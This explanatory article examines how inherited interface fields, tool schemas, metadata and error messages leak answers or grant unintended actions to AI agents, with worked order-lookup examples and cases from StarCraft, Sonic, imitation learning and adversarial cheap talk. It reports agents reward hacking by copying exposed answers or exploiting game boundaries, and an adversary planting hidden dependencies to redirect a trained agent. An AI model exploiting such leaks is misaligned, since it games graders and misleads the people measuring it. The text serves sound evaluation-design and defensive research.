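# Inherited interface fields and schemas as hidden channels for unintended agent behavior

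## What an agent's interface contains and how fields are inherited

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in steps. It receives some information, takes an action, receives the result and acts again. Its interface is everything through which it receives information and acts. The interface for a simulated robot arm may consist of 39 input numbers and four output numbers. For a language model that answers customers' questions, it may consist of a handful of software tools, their descriptions and the data they return.

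Developers rarely write an interface from scratch. They reuse a format, tool or web page from earlier work, and with it they get inherited fields, which are parts of the interface that were chosen for another purpose and never deliberately chosen for the new task. Some of these fields are harmless, but others give the agent an answer it should have worked out, or let it do something the new task's designer never considered. An agent that scores well with a field of the second kind in its interface may have done something other than the task.

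### Agent, environment, harness and grader

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. The environment is the world in which the agent acts, such as a physics simulator, a website, a folder of code, or a company's database. At each step, the agent receives an observation from the environment and responds with an action, which changes the environment. During training, the agent also receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step went, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward.

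The harness is the software around this loop that connects the agent to its tools, runs the task and records what happens. A grader then turns the agent's work into a score or a reward. The AI company Anthropic defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance, and one task can have several graders. Most graders compare the work with a reference answer, such as the correct result or a hidden test. The reference answer is an example of privileged information, which the environment or grader holds and the agent should not have.

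One environment can serve many tasks. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, treats the possible states, the possible actions and the rules for how states change as part of the environment, and the reward, starting conditions and stopping point as part of the task. Under this division, a developer who sets a new task in an old environment chooses a new goal but keeps the old list of actions, whether or not the new goal requires all of them.

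### What one step returns

Gymnasium, the maintained successor to a library called OpenAI Gym, is a widely used programming interface (API) for such environments. A program calls `reset()` to begin an attempt and then calls `step()` once for every action. Each call to `step()` returns five values:

```python
observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
```

| Value | What it contains | Who needs it |
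|---|---|---|
| `observation` | What the agent perceives, such as positions and velocities | The agent |
| `reward` | A number for the action just taken | The learning algorithm |
| `terminated` | True if the task has reached an end of its own, good or bad | The harness and the learning algorithm |
| `truncated` | True if something outside the task, usually a time limit, cut the attempt short | The harness and the learning algorithm |
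| `info` | Diagnostics: performance figures, hidden variables, parts of the reward | The developer |

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) relates this interface to a standard mathematical model, the partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a true state *s*, which the agent does not see. An action *a* leads to a new state *s′*, drawn from the distribution *T*(*s*, *a*). The agent then receives an observation drawn from *O*(*s′*), and the reward is *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). By choosing *O*, the designer decides how much of the state the agent observes. The `info` dictionary, which has no counterpart in the model, is a second route by which information can leave the environment.

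The information passed in that second way can be exactly what *O* leaves out. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, says on its reference page *Env* that `info` may contain "variables that are hidden from observations". Its tutorial *Create a Custom Environment* builds a small grid game and puts the agent's distance from its target into `info`, but advises that the learning algorithm should not use it. However, a comment in the sample code of the foundation's *Basic Usage* page describes an agent policy "that uses the observation and info", so a beginner could follow either page.

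As AI Engineer's *RL Environments and Simulators* points out, each application that uses Gymnasium determines which fields its agent receives. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, discards `info` unless the developer asks for particular entries. Another harness may convert the whole return value into text and append it to a language model's input. The same environment can therefore expose different fields to different agents, and its code alone does not show which fields a given agent sees.

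### An order lookup

AI Engineer illustrates the danger with an agent that must find an order's delivery date while the grader privately holds the expected answer. Suppose, to fill the case out, that the shop's order records contain no delivery date. The agent has to read when the parcel left and by which service, look up in a second tool how many days that service takes, and add the two. For reading the record it has a tool that the shop's developers once wrote for support staff. The agent learns about it from a tool schema, the machine-readable definition of a tool's name, description and parameters:

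```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Returns the complete record of an order.",
  "parameters": {
    "order_id":    {"type": "string"},
    "set_service": {"type": "string",
                    "description": "Optional. Changes the shipping service."}
  }
}
```

The agent calls the tool for order 4471 and gets this record:

```json
{
  "order_id": "4471",
  "dispatched": "2026-03-09",
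  "service": "economy",
  "staff_notes": "Told customer 14 March.",
  "expected_answer": "2026-03-17"
}
```

Economy parcels take eight days, so the right answer is 17 March. The agent can work that out from `dispatched` and `service`, or it can read the answer in the last line of the record, where testers on an earlier project stored it for their checking script. The tool returns that line because it returns the complete record. The staff note contains a promise that someone made on the phone before the parcel left late. The optional parameter `set_service` comes from the support desk, where staff used it to upgrade deliveries.

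No one made an obvious mistake. The tool works as described, the testers had a use for their field, and the designer of the new task saved a day's work by reusing the tool unchanged.

### Five routes of inheritance

In object-oriented programming, a new class can extend an existing one, its base class, and receive all of that class's parts without listing them. Every Gymnasium environment extends the library's `Env` class. OpenEnv, another library for agent environments, also has a base class for observations. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, this class contains a flag for the end of the attempt, a reward and an open-ended dictionary of metadata. Developers extend it to define their own observation types, and Hugging Face notes that `step()` fills in the flag and the reward. Someone who ported the order lookup to OpenEnv could define an observation with three fields (order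 number, dispatch date, service) and end up with six, including one for the reward. Whether the model sees that field again depends on the harness.

Wrappers have a similar effect. A wrapper is a layer of code around an environment that changes one thing, such as the scale of the actions, and leaves the rest unchanged. The Farama Foundation's *Wrappers* explains that a wrapper passes on the inner environment's observations, rewards and `info` unless its developer overwrites them. Gymnasium's usual command for creating an environment already adds wrappers in most cases. The documentation's example, a simulated hopping robot, has three before the user adds a fourth. A field therefore passes through every layer unless a developer deliberately writes code to drop it, and the developer of the outermost layer may never have looked at the innermost one.

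A benchmark that trains a single neural network on many tasks generally needs inputs of the same length for all of them. Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, therefore uses one fixed-length vector format for every task. *Meta-World+* (2025), which describes a revised version, gives the layout of the 39 numbers: 18 for the present moment, 18 for the moment before and three for the position of the goal. Each set of 18 covers the gripper and up to two objects, and a task with one object fills the second object's places with zeros. The agent may see the goal in some experiments, but the benchmark sets the goal's three numbers to zero in meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent must adapt to a new task by trying things out. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the 39-number format and masks the goal at every step, because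 the agent has to infer it. The vector still has a slot for the goal, so if someone left out the masking, the agent would receive the goal and the program would run without an error.

All 50 tasks also share the arm's action vector, so it always includes a number for the gripper. For tasks that do not need the gripper, the Farama Foundation's *Action Space* suggests masking that number or fixing it at a value that keeps the fingers closed.

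Compatibility with a standard API also produces fields that a task doesn't need. Up to version 0.26, Gym's `step()` returned four values, with a single `done` flag where there are now two. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* directs users of older environments to a compatibility layer. In the tutorial's grid game, `step()` doesn't use truncation but returns a constant `False` for it because the format includes that field. The constant is harmless, but habits from older versions can be riskier. Gym once reported time limits inside `info`, so a harness from that period had good reason to read the dictionary. If the harness forwards all of `info` to the agent, the agent also receives any hidden variables it contains.

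Developers also reuse lists of actions across tasks. Atari games share a list of 18 joystick and button combinations, but many games respond to fewer. By default, the Farama Foundation's library for these games limits the list to the actions that have an effect in the current game. When a developer copies a list of tools for a language model, the unneeded tools stay in it unless someone writes code to remove them. Along with `get_order`, the order lookup might inherit the support desk's tools for refunds and address changes.

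### Why developers share interfaces anyway

Towers and colleagues argue that researchers struggle to compare their results and build on each other's work without a standard interface. A standard lets any compatible training algorithm run on any compatible environment without new connecting code for each pair. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced its common interface together with a website where people could share results and compare algorithms. It also gave every environment a version number so that results would stay meaningful as the software changed.

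Gymnasium's versioning convention has the side effect of giving maintainers a legitimate reason to leave surplus fields in place. The convention is to issue a new version whenever a change alters an environment's behavior. A developer who removes a surplus field that agents have been using therefore has to start a new version, while the published scores apply to the old one.

Common formats can also make tasks look more alike than they are. AI Engineer notes that environments with the same interface still differ in what information is available, what actions do and what counts as success. For example, a reward field is harmless in a game that already shows the score on screen, but it can reveal a lot in a task where the agent should not know whether its last guess was right.

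### Information, permission and steering

An inherited field can supply information, permit an action, or steer the agent through its wording or value. The order lookup has an example of each. `expected_answer` supplies information that the agent would otherwise have to derive. `set_service` permits an action (in design terms, it creates an affordance). An agent might fill in this parameter because the schema lists it and a fuller call looks more correct, but doing so changes a customer's delivery, including the date the agent has to report. The staff note gives the wrong date, so it doesn't help with the task, but it steers an agent that trusts a colleague's remark more than its own arithmetic into answering 14 March.

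A single field can have several of these effects. `expected_answer` contains a date, and its name also marks that date as the one that matters. If the testers had called the field `aux_2`, the date would have been just as available, but an agent would have had much less reason to use it. Field names matter more for language models than for the robot arm. The arm's network receives an unlabeled number in a fixed position and can learn only through training whether the number is useful. A language model can read the label and may act on it the first time it encounters the field.

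The effects also need different repairs. Renaming `expected_answer` would weaken the cue but leave the information in place. Deleting `set_service` from the schema would keep the agent from learning about the parameter there, but the tool would still apply it if a call included it. AI Engineer makes the same point about action masks, which mark the currently valid choices. A mask guides selection, but the software that executes the action must still check permissions.

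### Hidden channels and covert channels

All of these fields are hidden channels, meaning routes by which information or control reaches an agent without the designer noticing. They need not carry a secret message. The term is easy to confuse with "covert channel," an older and narrower one from computer security.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it did not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed several ways the program could leak data. It could write to a file that its owner can read (a storage channel) or encode a few bits in the bill for its services (a legitimate channel put to a second use). It could also use a covert channel, which is "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a program can change the speed of the whole machine by varying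 how much it computes and how often it uses the disk, and another program running at the same time can measure the variation and decode it. Security researchers later widened the term "covert channel" to include storage channels.

Lampson's program deliberately sends data out to a receiver who knows how to decode it. In the order lookup, data flow in to the agent without anyone sending them, as plain text in a field meant to carry data. One of Lampson's conclusions also applies here. Blocking the leaks requires first listing the channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. An interface that has grown out of base classes, wrappers and copied tools poses the same difficulty, because the troublesome fields are the ones the designer does not think to check.

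### From exposure to a misleading score

The presence of `expected_answer` in the agent's input does not show that the agent used it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the source of the HackDetect audit method, describes a sequence of exposure, exploitation and a misleading score. Each step needs its own evidence. Exposure is unintended access to information or control that could affect the result. Exploitation is the agent's use of that access. The score is misleading if it then overstates the ability the task should measure.

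Three agents could all report 17 March and receive full marks with the same field exposed, the last line of the record. The first looks up the transit time and adds eight days to the dispatch date. The second copies the last line. The third does the sum and then compares its result with the last line before answering. The score is a sound measure of whether the first agent can work out a delivery date, despite the exposed field, but not of whether the second can. The third agent's score is harder to interpret, because one would have to know whether the agent would have caught a mistake without the field.

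We can't tell these agents apart from their final answers. A record of their tool calls helps somewhat, since the agent that copied may never have looked up a transit time, but it doesn't show how a model used the text it was given. Even this partial evidence is missing for the robot arm, because all 39 numbers enter the network's calculation at every step. A number's presence in the input is therefore no evidence that it changed the output.

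An agent can exploit its interface without intending to. If training rewards an agent for each correct date, it strengthens whatever behavior produced the date, and copying a line is easier to learn than looking up a transit time. Shao and colleagues observe that an agent can search, cache or read files in ordinary ways that fully comply with its instructions and still invalidate the measurement. Earning a score in a way that defeats the task's purpose is usually called reward hacking, whether or not it is deliberate.

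Exploitation and misleading scores can also occur separately. An agent may exploit an exposed answer by copying it into its work but receive no credit, perhaps because the stored answer was out of date. A faulty grader may also award full marks to an empty answer, making the score misleading even though the agent exploited nothing.

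## Surplus observation fields in reinforcement learning

The network that controls the simulated robot arm multiplies each of its 39 input numbers by weights, which training adjusts. In a standard neural network, the correction to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input's value times an error signal from later layers, whatever the designer intended the input to do. If an input tends to be high when one action earns more reward and low when another does, training strengthens its influence in favor of the better action. The policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, then depends on that input.

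*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) splits a robot's observation into a causal feature *u*, such as an object's shape and position, and a shortcut feature *v*, such as a background texture that always accompanied the object in the training data. A network can learn to rely on *v* because *v* is easier to learn, even if *u* predicts the right action better. An ideal policy satisfies *P*(*a* | *u*, *v*) = *P*(*a* | *u*), so changing the background would not change the action.

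### The value of a field

Suppose an agent receives a surplus field *z* along with *o*, which stands for everything else it has to go on, including its memory. The field's value is the best score attainable with it minus the best score attainable without it:

*V*(*z*) = max *J*(π(*o*, *z*)) − max *J*(π(*o*))

Here π is a policy, *J* is its average score, and each maximum is over all policies that use the listed inputs. The value can't be negative, because a policy that receives *z* can always ignore it. But the formula compares the best possible policies, and a learning algorithm may not find them, so an extra field can make a trained agent worse.

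A field has positive value only if it adds information about the right action. If the odds that each action is right stay the same whatever the field contains, no policy can gain by reading it. A random number adds no such information, and neither does an exact copy of another field.

A field that passes may still have no value, because its information may never change the best choice. Suppose exactly one of two equally likely actions is correct, and the agent has a cue that is right 80% of the time. A new field is right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of the cue's. The cue is right 90% of the time when the two agree and 63% of the time when they disagree. The agent should follow the cue either way, so the field does not raise its best score above 80%.

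Now replace that field with an inherited one that is right 95% of the time during training, again independently of the cue given the correct action:

| Cue | Inherited field | Share of training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% |
| Wrong | Right | 19% |
| Right | Wrong | 4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1% |

When the field and the cue disagree, the field is right almost five times as often. The best policy always follows the field and scores 95%, so the field adds 15 percentage points to the best possible score. The cue no longer changes the best choice, so an agent can reach the top training score without learning to read it.

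If the field becomes random in deployment, the policy that follows it scores 50%, while following the cue would still score 80%. Adding the field raised the training score by 15 points but left the agent 30 points worse in deployment than one that never had it.

### Winning StarCraft battles by the clock

Researchers documented this pattern well before the current generation of agents. One of the best-known cases involves the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one unit and sees only part of the battlefield, and the agents must cooperate to beat an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. SMAC became a popular benchmark for methods that teach agents to coordinate from partial information.

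Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested how much of their observations the agents needed. They compared policies that observed only the time step and the agent's own identity number with policies that received the usual observation plus the time step. They trained both kinds with two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, which could use the full game state during training but not when the agents fought.

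On four maps, MAPPO's clock-only policies did as well as those given the full observation. On others, such as the map with 27 units against 30, they did clearly worse but still won often. At least one of the two algorithms learned a good clock-only policy on all but four maps. Clock-only policies could win because every attempt at a SMAC map began with the same units in the same places and little happened at random afterwards, so an agent could play back a fixed sequence of moves.

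Ellis and colleagues mention in an appendix, however, that the clock-only MAPPO policies also had SMAC's mask of available actions, which permits an attack only when the target is within range. A policy could therefore favor attacking at every step, and the mask would block the attack until an enemy came within range. So the experiment shows that agents could win without most of their observation, but not that the time step was sufficient by itself.

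A second test supports the same conclusion. QMIX estimates how much reward the team can still expect. The researchers blanked out every feature of the game and trained another network to reproduce those estimates. Its typical error was 5% to 10% of the average estimate for most of a battle, and about 15% at its peak. On many maps, the positions and health of all the units added little once an agent had the time step.

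Ellis and colleagues responded with a new benchmark, SMACv2, which draws the team members and starting positions at random for each battle and gives different units different ranges. The clock-only policy failed on every map. The observation still included the time step, but an agent could no longer infer its surroundings from it.

The researchers also built a harder variant that hides an enemy from every agent except the first one to see it. At first, hiding the enemies made little difference to the win rate. The mask of available actions still revealed which enemies were in range, and the researchers believe it encouraged agents to always favor attacking. They removed the mask and, because this made the task harder, gave the agents six units against five enemies. Hiding the enemies then lowered the win rate considerably.

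In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of agents trained with and without memory in 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, including 12 from SMAX, a reimplementation of the StarCraft challenge. Memory reliably improved scores in 16 scenarios (43%), including all 12 from SMAX. But in all 37, the actions of agents with memory depended on what they had seen earlier, so an agent's use of an input is poor evidence that the input improves its performance.

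Tessera and colleagues also measured whether one agent's private information helps predict another agent's actions. It did on 67% of the maps in the original SMAC style and 67% of those in the SMACv2 style, so the redesign may not have made cooperation depend more on private information, as Ellis and colleagues had hoped it would. However, there were only three maps in the SMACv2 style. Tessera and colleagues also did not repeat the clock-only test, which leaves some doubt about what the memory was for, because an agent could also use it to count steps.

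This way of estimating value depends on the learning algorithm. Memory brought no significant gain in Hanabi, a card game in which players must infer their own cards from their partners' hints, and Tessera and colleagues attributed this to algorithms that used memory poorly. By contrast, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) collects tasks on which memory has been shown to raise the score.

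SMAC also had an unintended action. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand anecdotes, includes one from Jakob Foerster about early experiments with the benchmark. Rewards were rising as expected, but the agents had learned to run outside the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft's own AI then took over and fought the battle for them. SMAC's developers changed the boundary to prevent this.

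### Timers and clouds in Sonic

SMAC's agents won the battles they were given, but the problem is easier to see when researchers test agents on levels they haven't played. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* and tested them on 11 others. The agents saw the screen and earned reward for moving to the right.

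Maps of which pixels influenced the agent's choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. The game runs nearly the same way each time, so the timer indicates how far the agent is into a level and therefore which obstacle comes next. Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the same training reward of 5,000.

Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised average reward on the new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains are modest but larger than the standard deviation of 40 between runs. The scores remained far below 5,000, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because test attempts started from various points within the levels. Besides the timer, agents could use clouds and background textures as a shortcut, since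 these slide backwards as Sonic runs forwards and so track progress too. The influence maps highlighted them as well.

Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, meaning that the agent fits features of the observation that have no bearing on how the game works. To study it in isolation, they built a simple control problem in which the agent receives the true state twice, once as 100 numbers encoded the same way in every level and once as 1,000 numbers with a new random encoding in each level.

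The second copy adds no information. But with only one training level, a policy can reach the optimum by reading the first copy, the second, or any blend of the two, and nothing in training favors the first. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that the usual training procedure, gradient descent from a random starting point, can't remove the part of the policy that reads the second copy. That part produces errors on a new level. In their experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of surplus inputs.

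### The brake light

An agent can also learn from recorded demonstrations instead of rewards. In imitation learning, the training program adjusts a policy until its actions match an expert's in the same situations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger of a surplus field with two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Model B sees the same images with the dashboard covered.

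Drivers usually keep braking for a while once they have started, so the brake light predicts very well whether the expert is braking. Model A, which sees the light, learns to brake when it is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the model itself has braked, so when a pedestrian steps out, the light is off and the model drives on. Model B, which does not see the light, has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians, and it drives well. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard as a hidden common cause of the expert's braking and the light.

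The brake light is a thought experiment. In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues used two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, and gave some policies the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the Atari games, this was a small symbol on the screen. All the policies matched held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But when the policies chose the actions, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never caught up. In *Pong*, the policy with the extra input imitated the expert more accurately than the one without it, but played worse.

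De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier results from Wang and colleagues, who trained models to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without a record of the car's past positions:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
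| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model without history did better on all three driving measures, although the collision counts varied widely, and the model with history had the lower prediction error. A field's value thus depends on which score *J* stands for. The car's history is valuable if *J* measures agreement with the expert's recorded actions, which is the score that training optimizes. The designer cares about driving, however, and by that score these models did better without the history.

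To find out which inputs matter, de Haan and colleagues trained one policy on many random subsets of the inputs. They let it act with different subsets and kept the subset that earned the most reward. On the two control tasks, this identified the correct inputs within tens of attempts. The method requires letting the agent act and scoring the result, because it is impossible to separate causes from side effects using the demonstrations alone.

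### Later cases in robotics

The problem persists in newer models than the small networks of 2019. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) deals with robot models that receive camera images and a written instruction. If a camera angle, background or type of lighting was correlated with a particular task in the training data, the model may rely on it when choosing actions.

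*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports an experiment in which a real robot pulls books from a shelf. The robot should pull horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lies on top of the target. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls occurred more often against a white background and vertical pulls more often against another color. The researchers then tested the robot only with a white background. One diagnostic method compared successful and failed attempts and wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause of the failures. Another traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white, and the robot succeeded in 84% of attempts after the researchers rebalanced the data.

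More data doesn't always help, however. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a small module that corrects the actions of a large robot model whose weights stay fixed. When the large model goes wrong, a human operator takes over, and the module learns the difference between the operator's action and the model's. If the model proposes moving 5 mm left and the operator moves 2 mm right, the module should learn a correction of 7 mm to the right.

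A module that sees the action it is supposed to correct can cancel that action exactly by subtracting it, which leaves the module to learn the operator's whole movement. Guo and colleagues prove that, whatever the training data, the best module of this kind produces the same final actions as a policy trained from scratch to imitate the operator. The small module therefore has to produce the whole movement by itself in exactly those situations where the much larger model has already failed.

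The remedy is to withhold the proposed action from the module. A large enough module could presumably infer the proposal from the same camera images, so the remedy probably also depends on the module being small. On a plug-insertion task, the full method raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data, but this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from withholding the proposed action.

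### Zeros, padding and masked goals

Many surplus fields do no harm. Many of Gymnasium's standard tasks run on the MuJoCo physics simulator, and some older versions of these tasks include observation entries that are always zero. In Reacher, for example, an arm that moves in a flat plane has to touch a target. The older observation includes the vertical distance between fingertip and target, which is always zero because both stay in the same plane.

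An observation entry that is always zero gives the policy no information, and training can't make the policy rely on it. The correction to a first-layer weight is multiplied by the input's value, so the weights attached to this entry keep their random starting values unless some other part of the training procedure shrinks them. This is harmless as long as the entry stays at zero. If a later version of the simulator fills it with real measurements, those untrained weights start to influence the arm's movements.

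Meta-World's one-object tasks put zeros in the observation where the second object's data would go, and this case is more ambiguous. Within one such task, the zeros carry no information, like Reacher's vertical distance. Across many tasks, though, they distinguish one-object tasks from two-object tasks, which partly reveals the task to an agent that is supposed to identify it by trial and error. Whether this is a leak depends on the purpose of the experiment, since a real robot would also see how many objects are on the table.

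Meta-World sets the three goal entries in its observations to zero in some experiments. If someone forgets this mask, the entries may account for most of an agent's score.

### Steering a learner through irrelevant fields

A field with no useful information can still matter if someone else controls its contents. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) study a setting where an adversary writes a few extra numbers into the observations of a learner, which they call the victim. "Cheap talk" is a game theory term for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff.

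The adversary is deliberately limited to sending a message, which it computes from the current state *s* by a fixed rule *f*(*s*), so the victim observes (*s*, *f*(*s*)). The adversary can't hide any part of the state, change the rewards, alter how the environment responds, or see the victim's actions. The victim already has *s*, so the message adds no information. Lu and colleagues prove that a learner guaranteed to find an optimal policy will still find one, with the same score as without the channel. They also prove that the messages have no effect on a learner that stores a separate entry for every combination of state and message, provided it starts with no preference between messages.

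A neural network uses the same weights for every state instead of storing a separate entry for each, so an update made in one state also changes the policy in others. To exploit this, Lu and colleagues searched for a rule for choosing messages that would disrupt the whole course of training. They trained a fresh set of victim agents under each candidate rule, measured how well the victims performed, adjusted the rule and repeated the process. For the pole-balancing task Cartpole, the search used more than eight million victims and took two hours on four graphics processors.

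Victims that trained with the resulting adversary did far worse than those that received only zeros or messages from a random rule. In Cartpole, lessons from the early part of an attempt interfered with lessons from the late part. When Lu and colleagues instead trained the other party to help, victims learned faster than usual. The channel had no value in either case, but it strongly affected what the victims learned.

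The adversary could also take control after training. In Reacher, the victim learned to touch a blue circle while the adversary's messages built a hidden dependence on the extra numbers. After training, the adversary used a second message rule to exploit that dependence and make the arm reach for a yellow circle of the adversary's choosing. The adversary achieved its goals almost as well as an agent trained for them directly.

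This attack requires a lot of preparation, including training very many copies of a similar victim. An adversary that only adapted to the victim as it went along did less damage, and the victim eventually learned to ignore it. Still, an attacker needs access to only one part of the real system, a field that the designer considers too unimportant to protect. Lu and colleagues cite tags on content that a recommendation system learns from, and orders in a market that are too far from the current price to be filled. They suggest using knowledge of the task to filter out such fields. Detecting them automatically is hard because the attacker computes the messages from the state, which makes them look relevant.

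Control can also run from the agent to its environment. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who trained an agent to play the video game *Doom* inside a neural network that imitated the game. The agent's input included the imitation's internal memory, which no player of the real game can see. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing and extinguished fireballs that had begun to form. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy fails in the real game.

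### Should an agent ignore what it can see?

One could object that these agents did nothing wrong. A good decision-maker uses all the information it has, and in the two-cue example, a policy that ignored the field would have lost 15 points. On this view, the Sonic agent was right to read the timer, and only the designers are to blame for putting it on the screen.

The objection is correct for the situations in which the agent trained. In use, it depends on whether the field still exists and means the same thing. Suppose the inherited field works as before in a fraction *p* of cases and is random in the rest, and the agent can't tell which is which. Following the field scores 0.95*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), and following the cue scores 0.8, so the field is the better guide only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. The designer can't learn *p* from the training data and has to supply it from knowledge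 of where the agent will work.

Sonic's timer still exists in the new levels, but a reading of 40 seconds no longer predicts a particular obstacle. The brake light still works on the road, but it now shows the model's own braking instead of an expert's. The internal memory of the imitation *Doom* doesn't exist in the real game. By contrast, a robot that will always receive its goal from a user has good reason to rely on Meta-World's goal entries.

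SMAC is a harder case because its 14 battles stay fixed, so replaying a sequence of moves would be a good solution for someone who only wanted to win one of them. But researchers used the win rates to compare methods for teaching coordination under uncertainty, and on several maps an agent could win without dealing with much uncertainty. People therefore drew an unreliable conclusion from the scores, even though the time step itself was reliable.

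Removing every doubtful field isn't a safe default either, because the agent loses useful information in cases where the field would have been reliable. A driving model that can't see its past positions can't copy its last action from them, but it also loses a record of its recent speed.

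## Answers and hidden state in files, tool results and metadata

The timer in Sonic helped an agent only after long training had taught it to associate timer readings with particular obstacles. A language model can copy the expected answer from a tool's result on its first attempt, so designers keep the reference answer with the grader. The answer still often reaches models, usually because software between the grader and the model copies more than it needs to.

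### From the grader to the model

The answer to a task is often stored in the same record as the question. In the environment library of Prime Intellect, a company that builds reinforcement learning tools, each task is a dataset row with a `prompt` column for the model and optional `answer` and `info` columns for scoring. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, passes every column of a row to the environment's `reset()` method, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*. The text that `reset()` returns is the model's first observation, so the answer stays hidden only if the developer leaves it out of that text.

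Tool results offer another way through. On OpenReward, a platform for agent environments, every tool returns a single object with four parts: the text or images for the model, an optional reward, a flag for the end of the attempt, and optional metadata of any kind. Suppose the designer of the order lookup adds a tool for submitting the delivery date. To make the training logs easier to read, the designer stores the expected date in the metadata:

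```python
result = ToolOutput(
    blocks=[TextBlock(text="Answer recorded.")],
    reward=0.0,
    finished=False,
    metadata={"submitted": "2026-03-14", "expected": "2026-03-17"},
)
```

The model is meant to read "Answer recorded." A harness that forwards only `result.blocks` shows it just that. But the quickest way to turn an object into text in Python is `str(result)`, and for objects of this kind it typically prints every field:

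```
blocks=[TextBlock(text='Answer recorded.')] reward=0.0 finished=False
metadata={'submitted': '2026-03-14', 'expected': '2026-03-17'}
```

This is harmful only because the attempt continues (`finished` is `False`) and the model can submit 17 March on its next turn.

*Support multimodal tool responses in environment_factory for VLM training* (sergiopaniego, 2026) explains that TRL converted every tool response with `str(result)` until April 2026. The developers changed this because the conversion discarded images, not because it leaked anything. It leaks information only if the tool returns more than the model should see. In TRL's introductory example, the tool stores the reward in a variable for the reward function and returns one string to the model. A developer who returned the whole observation instead would have sent the model the reward and metadata too.

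OpenEnv makes that mistake a little harder. Hugging Face's *Core API* describes a function that sends the harness an observation, with the reward, the end flag and the metadata in separate entries beside it. The harness can then forward the observation and drop the rest, but the separation is lost if it prints the whole package.

Error messages take a similar path. When a tool fails, it raises an exception with a message written for a programmer. TRL catches the exception and feeds the message to the model as the tool's response. Hugging Face recommends this as the way to signal an invalid action or the end of a game, and it makes sense, since a model that learns why a call failed can correct it. However, the same path carries every other exception too. The grading code for the order lookup might contain this line:

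```python
assert submitted == expected, f"expected {expected}, got {submitted}"
```

A wrong date then produces the message "expected 2026-03-17, got 2026-03-14". For a developer debugging the grader, this is a good error message.

A safer tool reports only whether the model's answer was right. In an OpenReward example in Hugging Face's TRL documentation, the tool compares the model's text with a target and returns "match" or "no match". The target isn't secret here, because the task is to echo it. Even with a hidden target, an agent with unlimited submissions can find the answer by trying them all when there are few plausible ones, such as the perhaps ten plausible delivery dates for a parcel.

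### Hidden tests named in feedback

In programming tasks, a record that developers need for one purpose can leak information when used for another. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) presents 32,079 such tasks from 3,617 public code repositories, intended mainly for training agents. Each task comes from a real change by a project's developers. The agent receives the code from before the change and a description of the problem, and has to write its own fix.

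To build a task, the pipeline splits the developers' change into the solution and its tests. It adds the new tests to the old code and runs the project's full test suite, then applies the solution and runs the suite again. A task is usable only if at least one test fails in the first run and passes in the second. Epoch AI, describing an older benchmark of the same design, calls these fail-to-pass tests. The grader later uses them to check the agent's fix.

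Comparing the two runs requires knowing the result of each test, and every project prints its results differently. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore had a language model write parsers for each repository, which convert the printed output into a list of test names, each marked pass, fail or error. They also ran every candidate task three times and discarded those whose lists changed between runs.

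An agent being trained should not see it. But when Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, used these tasks for training, every failed submission returned each hidden test by name with its status. For a task about parsing text, the feedback could have looked like this invented example:

```
test_empty_string_returns_none       FAILED
test_trailing_comma_raises_error     FAILED
test_simple_list                     PASSED
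```

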